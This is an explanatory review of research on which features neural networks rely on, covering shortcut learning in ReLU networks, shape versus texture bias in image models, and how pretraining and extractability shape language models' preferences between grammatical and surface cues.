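Hermann and colleagues next ask what would happen to the output if they stretched one feature of the class centre slightly and left the eigenfunctions as they were. They compare only the shape of the output before and after, and ignore its overall size. In the linear network the output is always a multiple of the same eigenfunction. Stretching either feature makes it larger or smaller but can't change its shape, so the network is equally insensitive to both features. In the ReLU network, the stretch affects the two eigenfunctions by different amounts. The mixture changes, and by an amount that depends on which feature the researchers stretched. The difference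 in sensitivity between the features has the same sign as

(α_sμ_s)² − (α_cμ_c)²

A ReLU network is thus more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the core feature.

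### What the proof leaves out

This argument covers only a network with one hidden layer of nearly unlimited width, so it doesn't explain why depth makes the bias worse. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and shrinks the spread of each class towards zero. In an appendix, Hermann and colleagues ran the calculation with the exact ReLU kernel on 50 training examples and found the same pattern. But the spread in that check was still only 0.01 against a mean of 1, whereas in the experiments the spread was 1 and the core feature's mean was 1.28.

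If we assume very little spread within each class, both features predict the label almost perfectly, and μ only indicates how reliable a feature would be with more noise.

The theorem also gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. The two features' sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. Enlarging a feature by 10% reduces the similarity between the old and new output shapes by less than one part in a trillion. A bias of 0.53 in a trained network needs further explanation, perhaps that a finite network's kernel changes over many training steps.

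### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of tight clusters "somewhat risky" and include the spread within clusters in their analysis. They also study a different source of shortcuts. In their data, the shortcut matches the label in most examples, so the matching examples form large clusters and the few conflicting ones form small clusters.

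They show that, in a linear network, a larger cluster gives an eigenfunction with a larger eigenvalue. Suppose the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, each at a distance *m* from zero. A cluster that holds a share π of the examples then has

eigenvalue = σ² + π*m*²

weight after training = π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. The eigenvalue sets the speed of learning, because the remaining error in that direction shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*) over training time *t*, with η the learning rate. The weight is the influence that the direction keeps once training with mean squared error has finished.

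For two clusters with 95% and 5% of the examples and *m* = 1, the formulas give:

| Variance σ² | Large cluster learned faster by | Final weights, large and small | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 19 times | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 16 times | 0.99 and 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 7 times | 0.90 and 0.33 | 2.7 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the majority pattern much sooner, but the minority pattern catches up. When they are spread out, the majority keeps more influence however long training lasts. Lim and colleagues found the same in a small ReLU network trained on four clusters, where the clusters' relative sizes shifted the boundary between classes only when the clusters had high variance.

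This is compatible with the claim that linear networks have no bias, because the two studies use different baselines. Lim and colleagues derive their weights from the function that minimises squared error over the data. Hermann and colleagues calculate an optimal classifier with a least-squares method and subtract its reliance on a feature from the network's before they call anything a bias. A linear network that reached the least-squares solution would show no bias on their measure, but it could still fail badly on examples that conflict with the majority. People who worry about shortcuts usually care about that failure, whether or not the training data justified it.

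The loss function also matters. Paren cites a result by Puli and colleagues that linear models can fail to use the label even when the input contains it. The usual explanation is that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, keeps pushing the two classes further apart and so favours features that do this easily. A strong penalty on large outputs stops this push, but Lim and colleagues prove that it only moves a linear network to the solution that squared error would give. The majority still dominates that solution, so they conclude that the push for a wide margin can't be the only cause. The networks of Hermann and colleagues fit this conclusion, since they were trained with squared error.

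### Measuring availability in larger networks

Lim and colleagues also measure availability in real data, by how closely the labels a feature would assign align with the eigenvectors of a network's kernel that have the largest eigenvalues. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images from one pixel to a 7 × 7 square, its availability rose, which is consistent with the circle experiment.

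On Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrities' hair colour, a pretrained ResNet-18 had higher availability for a shortcut label than for the true one. In Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird only if the scene is also water". This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the researchers constructed the shortcut label by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so the label would be expected to fit them. The differences in test accuracy were also small, about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds.

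They also list other limits. The theory covers only linear networks and Gaussian clusters, and the result on eigenvalues assumes infinite width. A larger distance *m* raises an eigenvalue but tends to lower the corresponding final weight, so the eigenvalues may not accurately reflect how much a feature matters after training. The measure of availability also failed when a dataset contained more than one shortcut. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch first learned to label every bird a landbird, because most of them were. The background then scored lower on availability than the true label, although the network's final predictions followed the background.

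Both teams found that pretraining changes availability. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, froze it and trained only its final layer on Waterbirds. The model was still sensitive to the background, though they report that pretraining helped. Lim and colleagues found a larger change with pictures of cats and dogs, in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the colour-based label was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the model's predictions depended on colour. In a copy pretrained on ImageNet, the true label was more available throughout, and the predictions mostly followed the animal. However, ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats, so the pretrained copy had already learned the distinction the new task needed.

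## Shape and texture in image models

In the cat-and-dog experiment, pretraining on ImageNet led a network to classify by animal instead of colour. But ImageNet also gives networks preferences that people don't share. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet mostly classify objects by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. Shape is therefore the intended concept, and texture is the rival feature.

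### The cue-conflict test

Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues made them conflict by using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, in 16 categories such as bear, clock and bottle. The four networks they tested had recognised all the original pictures.

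The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match one of the two features:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that names the shape in 12% of the images and the texture in 48% scores 12/60, or 20%. The 40% of images where it names neither do not affect the score.

Ten people, who saw each image briefly and then clicked on a category, scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

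### Where the texture preference came from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape. One piece of evidence was a network that can use only 9-pixel-wide patches of 224-pixel-wide images. Its five best guesses included the right ImageNet label 70.0% of the time, although no patch that small shows an object's overall shape.

They then built Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph keeps its outlines but takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. The patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, with a shape-bias score of 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the difference came from the training images.

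Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained networks from scratch on images with conflicting features, using shape labels in some runs and texture labels in others. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two features then differ only in size. Both networks they tried learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and one needed less data to learn the large letter.

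They traced much of the texture preference to random cropping, a routine step in training. Standard ImageNet training varies each photograph by showing the network random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its texture, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. Training with central crops instead raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random colour changes, blur and noise, which make texture less reliable, also raised it. A ResNet-50 trained for longer with stronger versions of these changes and larger crops scored 62.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

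Networks that classify by texture can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen activations of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to decode shape or texture from images in which the two conflict. In the convolutional layers, the probes identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% (chance is 6.25%). Yet the same network, trained with central crops, had a shape-bias score of only 37.5%, so it favored texture even though shape was easier to decode. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode (80.9% against 66.2%), which matches the network's choices. In both networks, shape became harder to decode in the final layers, so part of the preference for texture arises late, as the network turns its activations into a label.

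### Larger and different pretraining

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let each patch draw on all the others. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that these models lean more towards shape than convolutional networks do. How far across the image a network can combine information seems to matter more than whether it uses attention, the transformer's way of combining it. When Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention to nearby positions only, its shape bias barely changed (23.2% with convolution, 20.2% with attention). *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that a convolutional network with unusually wide filters had a higher shape bias than a transformer restricted to local windows.

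Larger models may also come closer to human preferences between shape and texture. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their model matched these preferences better than any before it. The largest earlier model of its kind had 4 billion parameters. More training data doesn't always have this effect. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on 100 million additional photographs. It was generally more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but both had a shape-bias score of 21%.

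Another change is to train on images together with text. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learns to match pictures with their captions, and a widely used vision transformer trained this way scores about 60%. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, caption training raises the score of transformers but not of convolutional networks. CLIP also saw different pictures from those in ImageNet, and far more of them, so the captions may not be responsible for its score. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) makes a closer comparison on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset, and reports that models trained with language guidance relied much less on texture than standard ones.

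Approaches other than text can also raise the score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them, favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops.

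Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested two families of large vision transformers: OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. On the original test, all three DINOv2 models but only one of the three OpenCLIP models favoured shape by a statistically significant margin. On the team's new test, all six did. Current image models of this kind thus favour shape much more than the ResNet-50 of 2018 did, but their choices on the older test still don't match people's.

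### Changing the preference with a prompt

A vision-language model connects an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model, so users can ask about a picture in words. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the conflicting images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Most models chose shape more often than texture, with scores from 52.9% to 73.8%. The models tested, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about the chat models of 2026.

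The team then changed only the wording of the prompt. They asked InternVL-Chat 1.1 to identify the shape or the texture, and also tried prompts that another language model had found by trial and error. InternVL-Chat's score ranged from 49% to 72% across these prompts, with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the final test, so it shows that effective wordings exist but not how well they would work on other images. In most models, asking for texture had a larger effect than asking for shape, because the neutral prompt already gave results close to those of the shape prompt.

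The limited effect resembles what happened when Si and colleagues named the less favoured rule to GPT-3. Similarly, when Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and name the texture, their score fell only from 96% to about 70%.

The image encoders in these models seem to pass on both shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues take it as a sign of this that a vision-language model's score differed from its own encoder's by as much as 9.5 points. The language model then used one feature and largely ignored the other. In one model they examined closely, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. A prompt can therefore change which feature a model uses without further training, but by this measure it can't make every feature equally salient.

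### Does the score measure reliance on texture?

Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a model recognises either feature. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The score can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. The usual procedure considers only the 16 categories in the test. When Kim and colleagues allowed convolutional networks to predict any of their ImageNet labels, average accuracy fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture.

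People also find the images hard. In a study with 88 participants, agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which makes texture more available to a network. They also note that people in the original study answered by clicking icons of the objects' outlines, which may have drawn attention to shape. Instead, they removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid breaks up the overall shape, and a fine one also breaks up its parts. The table gives the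 share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 grid shuffled | 6 × 6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture, but comparing the columns is risky because the alterations differ in strength. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. They also picked most of the photographs from those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently.

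Comparing the rows is safer because the models and people were all tested on the same alterations. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and barely affected people's, so the network relied on texture more than people did, even if the original test exaggerated the difference. Modern training brought the same architecture much closer to people, and CLIP came closest of the models tested.

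### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that relies on shape should be more robust, because noise and bad weather disturb textures more than outlines. Their results support this only in part. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. The corruption error summarises mistakes on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

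| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape-bias score of 81%, did no better on damaged pictures overall than the ordinary one. It made fewer errors on noisy pictures but more on most blurred ones and on those with altered brightness. The overall gains came from training on both stylised and ordinary images, so the greater variety of training images may explain them just as well as a preference for shape. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a later training method that raised the shape-bias score without improving accuracy on damaged pictures.

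Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the idea on 48 networks that were trained in different ways but all had the ResNet-50 architecture, so that differences in design couldn't affect the results. A higher shape-bias score went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and didn't consistently predict accuracy on damaged ones. Among networks without adversarial training, the score was moderately related to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other pictures that show familiar objects in a new style. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on such pictures peaked at a score of about 50%.

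Hermann and colleagues found a similar pattern for sketches. As they added changes to the training images, ResNet-50's accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 29.8% and its score from 19.5% to 36.1%. Further changes raised the score to 62.2% but accuracy on sketches only to 30.5%.

The relation between shape preference and ImageNet accuracy can even reverse depending on which networks are compared. Kim and colleagues found that when they varied the training of a single architecture, networks that preferred texture on the original test were more accurate on ImageNet. When they varied the architecture and kept the training fixed, networks that preferred shape were more accurate. Their own test measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately, by how high a network ranks the right label when only one of the two features is present. Across the differently trained ResNet-50s, accuracy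 rose with both sensitivities. However, this accuracy was measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and a network that is better at recognising objects might well do better on both halves of the test for that reason alone.

Shape isn't the right feature for every task. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture reduced accuracy much more for networks trained on satellite images than for networks trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines, so training a model to prefer shape could make it worse at telling them apart.

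## Grammar or surface cues: how much pretraining a language model needs

AlexNet classified by texture even though probes could read shape more easily from its convolutional layers. Language models can also represent a feature without relying on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Alex Warstadt and colleagues at New York University measured how much pretraining text a model needs before it prefers a rule of English grammar to a surface cue that fits the same labels.

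### One test item

Warstadt and colleagues made 20 sentence-sorting tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features. The grammatical features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb in the "-ing" form, and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep", which describes Sue's attitude, unlike "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case.

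One task pairs the "-ing" main verb with the word "the":

| Use | Sentence | "-ing" main verb | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
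| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

Both features fit the fine-tuning labels, but a model that relies on "the" gets both test sentences wrong. All four sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so the model has to identify the main verb rather than just detect the ending. The test sentences also have a different structure from the fine-tuning sentences, so memorising the template doesn't work.

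The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels on such test sentences:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the model's 1s and 0s that match the grammatical rule, and FP and FN count the 1s and 0s that don't. If the model follows grammar on 45 of 50 sentences in each class, the score is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / 2,500, or 0.8. If it follows the surface cue on 45 of 50 in each class, the score is −0.8. A score near 0 could mean that the model mixes the two rules or that it learned neither.

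### Representing a feature and preferring it

To rule out the second possibility, the team also fine-tuned each model on control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label. These tasks show whether a model represents a feature well enough to learn to use it. The ambiguous tasks then show which of two features it tends to rely on.

All thirteen models used the design of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in hidden words. The researchers pretrained twelve of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and online books. The thirteenth was the published RoBERTa, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

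Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on adjectives and the "eager" construction. On the ambiguous tasks, every model the team pretrained used surface cues more often than grammar. Only the published RoBERTa favoured grammar with any consistency, and it still used the surface cue in many runs. Models could thus learn some grammatical features after a million words of pretraining, but they needed more than a thousand times as much text to develop a general preference for grammar.

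The preference was easier to shift than this suggests. The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 fine-tuning sentences with ones in which the two features disagreed and the label followed grammar. The more text a model was pretrained on, the fewer of these sentences it needed to favor grammar.

Marty and colleagues' later compression theory lets us express this in bits. A surface rule that fails on 10 of 10,000 sentences leaves about 114 bits unexplained, one that fails on 30 leaves about 295, and one that fails on 100 leaves about 808. On this theory, the number of failures at which a network switches to the grammatical rule indicates how many more bits that rule takes to describe.

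| Words in pretraining | Disagreeing sentences at the switch | Implied extra bits for the grammatical rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 | more than 808 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 | 295 to 808 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 | 114 to 295 |
| about 30 billion | about 0 | about 0 |

These bit counts are only a rough translation, because Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure description length and the theory assumes that training finds the shortest description. But they fit Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining shortens the description of the intended rule.

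The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. The published RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, and the models trained on 1 million words had about a third as many parameters as the largest ones. The test sentences came from templates and were often implausible, such as one about a lawyer sinking canoes. The results also varied a lot between pairs of features. Most models relied on grammar more than sentence length, even without any sentences in which the two disagreed, but they relied much more on title case than on grammar. The published RoBERTa was the only model that usually ignored the word "the" when it perfectly predicted the label.

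Later work with small models found the same gap. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models pretrained on limited text, used these tasks as a hidden test (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Mini Minds* (2023) reports that two small models built for the competition scored above 0.9 on nearly all the control tasks and lower on the ambiguous ones.

### Measuring how hard a feature is to extract

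A control task shows only whether a model can learn a feature. Lovering and colleagues tested how hard a feature is to learn, using description length, which Voita and Titov had proposed as a measure for probes.

The procedure sends the labels in blocks. The first block takes one bit per label, because there are no earlier labels to train a classifier on. For each later block, a classifier trained on all the previous blocks predicts the labels, and the better it predicts them, the fewer bits the block takes. The invented figures below apply this to the earlier example of the word "dog".

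| Block | Contains "dog": bits per label | Total | "Dog" is the subject of "run": bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.70 | 140 |
| Next 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.30 | 120 |
| Last 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.02 | 16 |
| All 1,600 | | 144 | | 466 |

By the last block, both classifiers are equally good, so a test of final accuracy would show no difference. The second feature still takes more than three times as many bits to encode, because its classifier needed more examples to reach that level.

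Lovering and colleagues call the feature that determines the label the target (*t*) and a feature that merely tends to accompany it spurious (*s*). Their measure compares the two:

relative extractability = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

MDL stands for minimum description length, the total number of bits. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. If, in the example, the word "dog" were the spurious feature and its role as subject were the target, the ratio would be 144 / 466, or 0.31.

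Training these classifiers could change all of the model's parameters, unlike training the linear probes described earlier. The measure therefore shows how quickly the pretrained model learns a feature in fine-tuning, which makes it similar to the one Marty and colleagues later used for networks without pretraining.

### Extractability against evidence

Lovering and colleagues wanted to explain a failure of BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of word overlap were labeled "implies". But the other 10% were counterexamples, and probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

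They hypothesized that which feature a model uses is determined by the features' relative extractability and the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target. Each such example is evidence against the spurious feature.

They first tested this on a small recurrent network, without pretraining, that classified lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was that the list contained a 2. When the target was that the list contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule once 0.1% of the examples were exceptions. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits to describe as the spurious feature, the network failed even when a large share of the examples were exceptions.

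The main experiment used 20 tasks that required telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence an exception, because it keeps the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb but is no longer grammatical. For each task, the researchers found the smallest share of exceptions at which a model classified almost perfectly, then measured how that share correlated with relative extractability.

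| Model | Correlation with relative extractability | Correlation with MDL(*s*) alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

The negative numbers mean that models needed fewer exceptions when the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models generally used it even without any exceptions in the training data. For RoBERTa, however, the difficulty of the spurious feature alone predicted the result about as well as the ratio did. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown a causal link. That would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

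This could explain the RoBERTa results. A model can pass a control task and still need many more bits to extract the grammatical feature than the surface one. With more pretraining, models may appear to learn which features matter partly because grammar keeps getting easier to extract. Neither team tested this, since one varied the amount of pretraining without measuring bits and the other measured bits without varying the amount of pretraining. A later result is consistent with this explanation, though. *More Room for Language* (2024) reran the 20 tasks on other models and found that sentence length was the hardest surface feature to detect. Length was also the surface feature that RoBERTa models were least inclined to use.

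Lovering and colleagues conclude that a representation encodes a feature well enough only if the model can extract it as easily as surface features of the text. This is a much higher standard than requiring that a probe can find the feature. Their conclusion also suggests that fine-tuning may fail to make a model use a concept that is still hard to extract after pretraining, even if the labels are perfect.

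Extractability also seems to matter when training uses rewards instead of labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure in this setting and reports that fine-tuning favors more extractable features. However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts such as word overlap made those shortcuts easier to extract. So although extractability before fine-tuning may predict which feature a model will use, extractability afterwards is a poor guide to which one it is using.

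### Learning from examples in the prompt

Prompting involves no fine-tuning, so there is no learning speed to measure. Si and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to define extractability in this setting, so they measured preferences only by behaviour. Their prompts contained sixteen examples, all of which fitted two features. The table shows how often each version of GPT-3 followed the dataset's intended feature on test inputs where the two features conflicted.

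| Intended feature | Rival feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | source (film site or Yelp) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Second sentence follows from first | genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Second sentence follows from first | word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to a yes/no question | word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
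| Toxicity | length | 36.6% | 45.9% |

The strong preference for sentiment over length and punctuation fits the idea that pretraining makes some meaningful features more salient than surface ones. But the original GPT-3 was almost evenly split between sentiment and the source of the review, and it used the genre of a text far more than the logical relation between its sentences. Genre is also a feature of meaning, so the difference wasn't simply between deep and shallow features. The model may have used whichever meaning was easier to recognise.

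The effect of exceptions depended on which feature competed with sentiment. The researchers replaced half of the sixteen examples with ones whose labels matched the rival feature instead of sentiment. When the rival was the source of the review, the instruction-tuned model followed sentiment on only 0.7% of test inputs. When it was the final punctuation mark, the model still followed sentiment on 98.0%. RoBERTa had changed its rule after a few dozen exceptions among 10,000 sentences, but in the punctuation case eight exceptions out of sixteen examples made almost no difference. Si and colleagues suggest that prompting works partly because the model recognises a task it already knows. Sorting reviews by sentiment would be familiar, and sorting them by punctuation much less so.

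Label words were sometimes more effective than exceptions. For the pairs of sentences, labelling by genre with the question "Source?" and a word such as "government" raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre from 34.1% to 96.6%. The same method did not increase its use of word overlap, which went from 39.2% to 36.1%. The researchers suspect that overlap is harder for models to recognise.

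### Features that people find salient

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. Each sentence was labeled X or Y, and either of two features could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The other prompts paired a religious leader with the pronoun's gender, or a proper name with a negation such as "is not".

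In one test, people and models classified a sentence after seeing two labelled examples, which didn't settle which feature determined the label, and an instruction that didn't name the category. Models generally scored about 50% or less, so they showed no strong overall preference for the intended feature. People also scored about 50%, except when the label depended on negation, where they were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially salient and that models don't. Their suggestion rests on very few answers, since 51 people took part in the whole test and each answered one prompt.

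When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect and the largest models trained with human feedback came close. Neither size nor human feedback was enough alone, since the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and smaller models trained with human feedback both did poorly.

A second test gave twenty examples in which the two features varied independently. Six random examples would leave both features possible only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), so an ideal learner would quickly identify the right feature. All the models did considerably worse than an ideal learner, although the best ones did better than the people.

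Fine-tuning the original GPT-3 on 272 prompts, each with several examples that gradually made clear which feature mattered, closed the gap with the instruction-tuned version. The improvement carried over to two features absent from the fine-tuning prompts. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts had no effect. The model had apparently learned a general skill of using evidence that distinguishes two features, rather than a preference for one of them.

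Such ambiguity can also arise by accident. In another experiment, the prompt asked for commands to create online storage for different people, and both examples happened to pair a Japanese name with a storage location in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes moved the location out of Japan, much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from a given country made the model almost perfect on other names from that country. Asking a model which rule it is using is a less reliable remedy, because even the models that performed best often failed to name the right feature when Tamkin and colleagues asked them.

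### Whether the order of preference has held

The strength of a cue depends on which cue it competes with, so there is no single ranking for newer models to keep or lose. Length almost never beat sentiment in GPT-3, but the original version favored length over toxicity. Instruction tuning also reversed several preferences in the GPT-3 family, so pretraining alone doesn't determine them.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on two tasks. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples, which fitted either several rules or only the intended one. Both models did better on both tasks when the examples fitted only the intended rule, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. Ambiguous examples therefore still reduce the accuracy of large models, but the experiment measured only accuracy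 on the intended task, not which other feature the models preferred.

GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment, but a model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews learned to predict "positive" when a review mentioned ambiance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the training set, in which every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did, so sentiment fitted the labels equally well. The difference between the results could come from the method, the model or the cue. The fine-tuning set had 4,038 reviews, while GPT-3's prompts contained sixteen examples.

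Recent work more strongly supports the idea that ease of extraction predicts which features a model will use than it supports any particular ranking of features. One example is Mehri and Schütze's 2026 result on linear readability, though it concerns recalled facts, not competing cues.

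## Which known facts a fine-tuned model extends

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to answer "crab" for Paris, Madrid and several other European cities. A model that knows which continent each city is on could infer that Munich should get "crab" too. The models Mehri and Schütze tested made this kind of inference well for some types of fact and badly for others, including some that the models could recall.

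Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and inert for a given task if the model can recall it but can't use it to learn anything further. They care about this because much of a language model's usefulness comes from inferring things that nobody wrote down. If the pretraining text describes a woman who grew up in France and writes books in French but never names her native language, a model should still infer that it is French.

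### Replacing continents with animals

A relation pairs subjects with answers, such as places with continents. For each relation, the researchers assigned every answer a random animal, for example a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences that linked some of the subjects to the animals assigned to their answers. One sentence ended "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The sentences described a made-up novel so that the model would not learn falsehoods about the real world. Training used four wordings, and the test used a fifth to ask about subjects absent from training. The training data did not explain how the animals related to continents.

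At least two rules fit such data. The model can choose an animal by continent, or it can memorise an animal for each place. Every model reached 100% accuracy on its training subjects, which either rule would produce, but only the continent rule helps the model answer for Munich.

Marty and colleagues' compression theory suggests roughly what decides whether a model memorises each place's animal or goes by continent. Memorising which of five animals goes with each of 100 places, in five equal groups, takes 100 × log₂ 5, or about 232 bits. Recording which animal goes with which continent takes only log₂(5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or about 7 bits. Going by continent therefore has the shorter description if extracting the continents takes the model less than about 225 bits. Mehri and Schütze didn't measure description length.

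### Three measures

| Measure | Model | What counts as right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | pretrained | a probe predicts the original answer from the activations for the subject | Paris: Europe |
| Recall | pretrained | the model completes a sentence with the original answer | "Paris is located in": Europe |
| Generalization | fine-tuned | the model gives the new label to a subject absent from training | Munich: crab |

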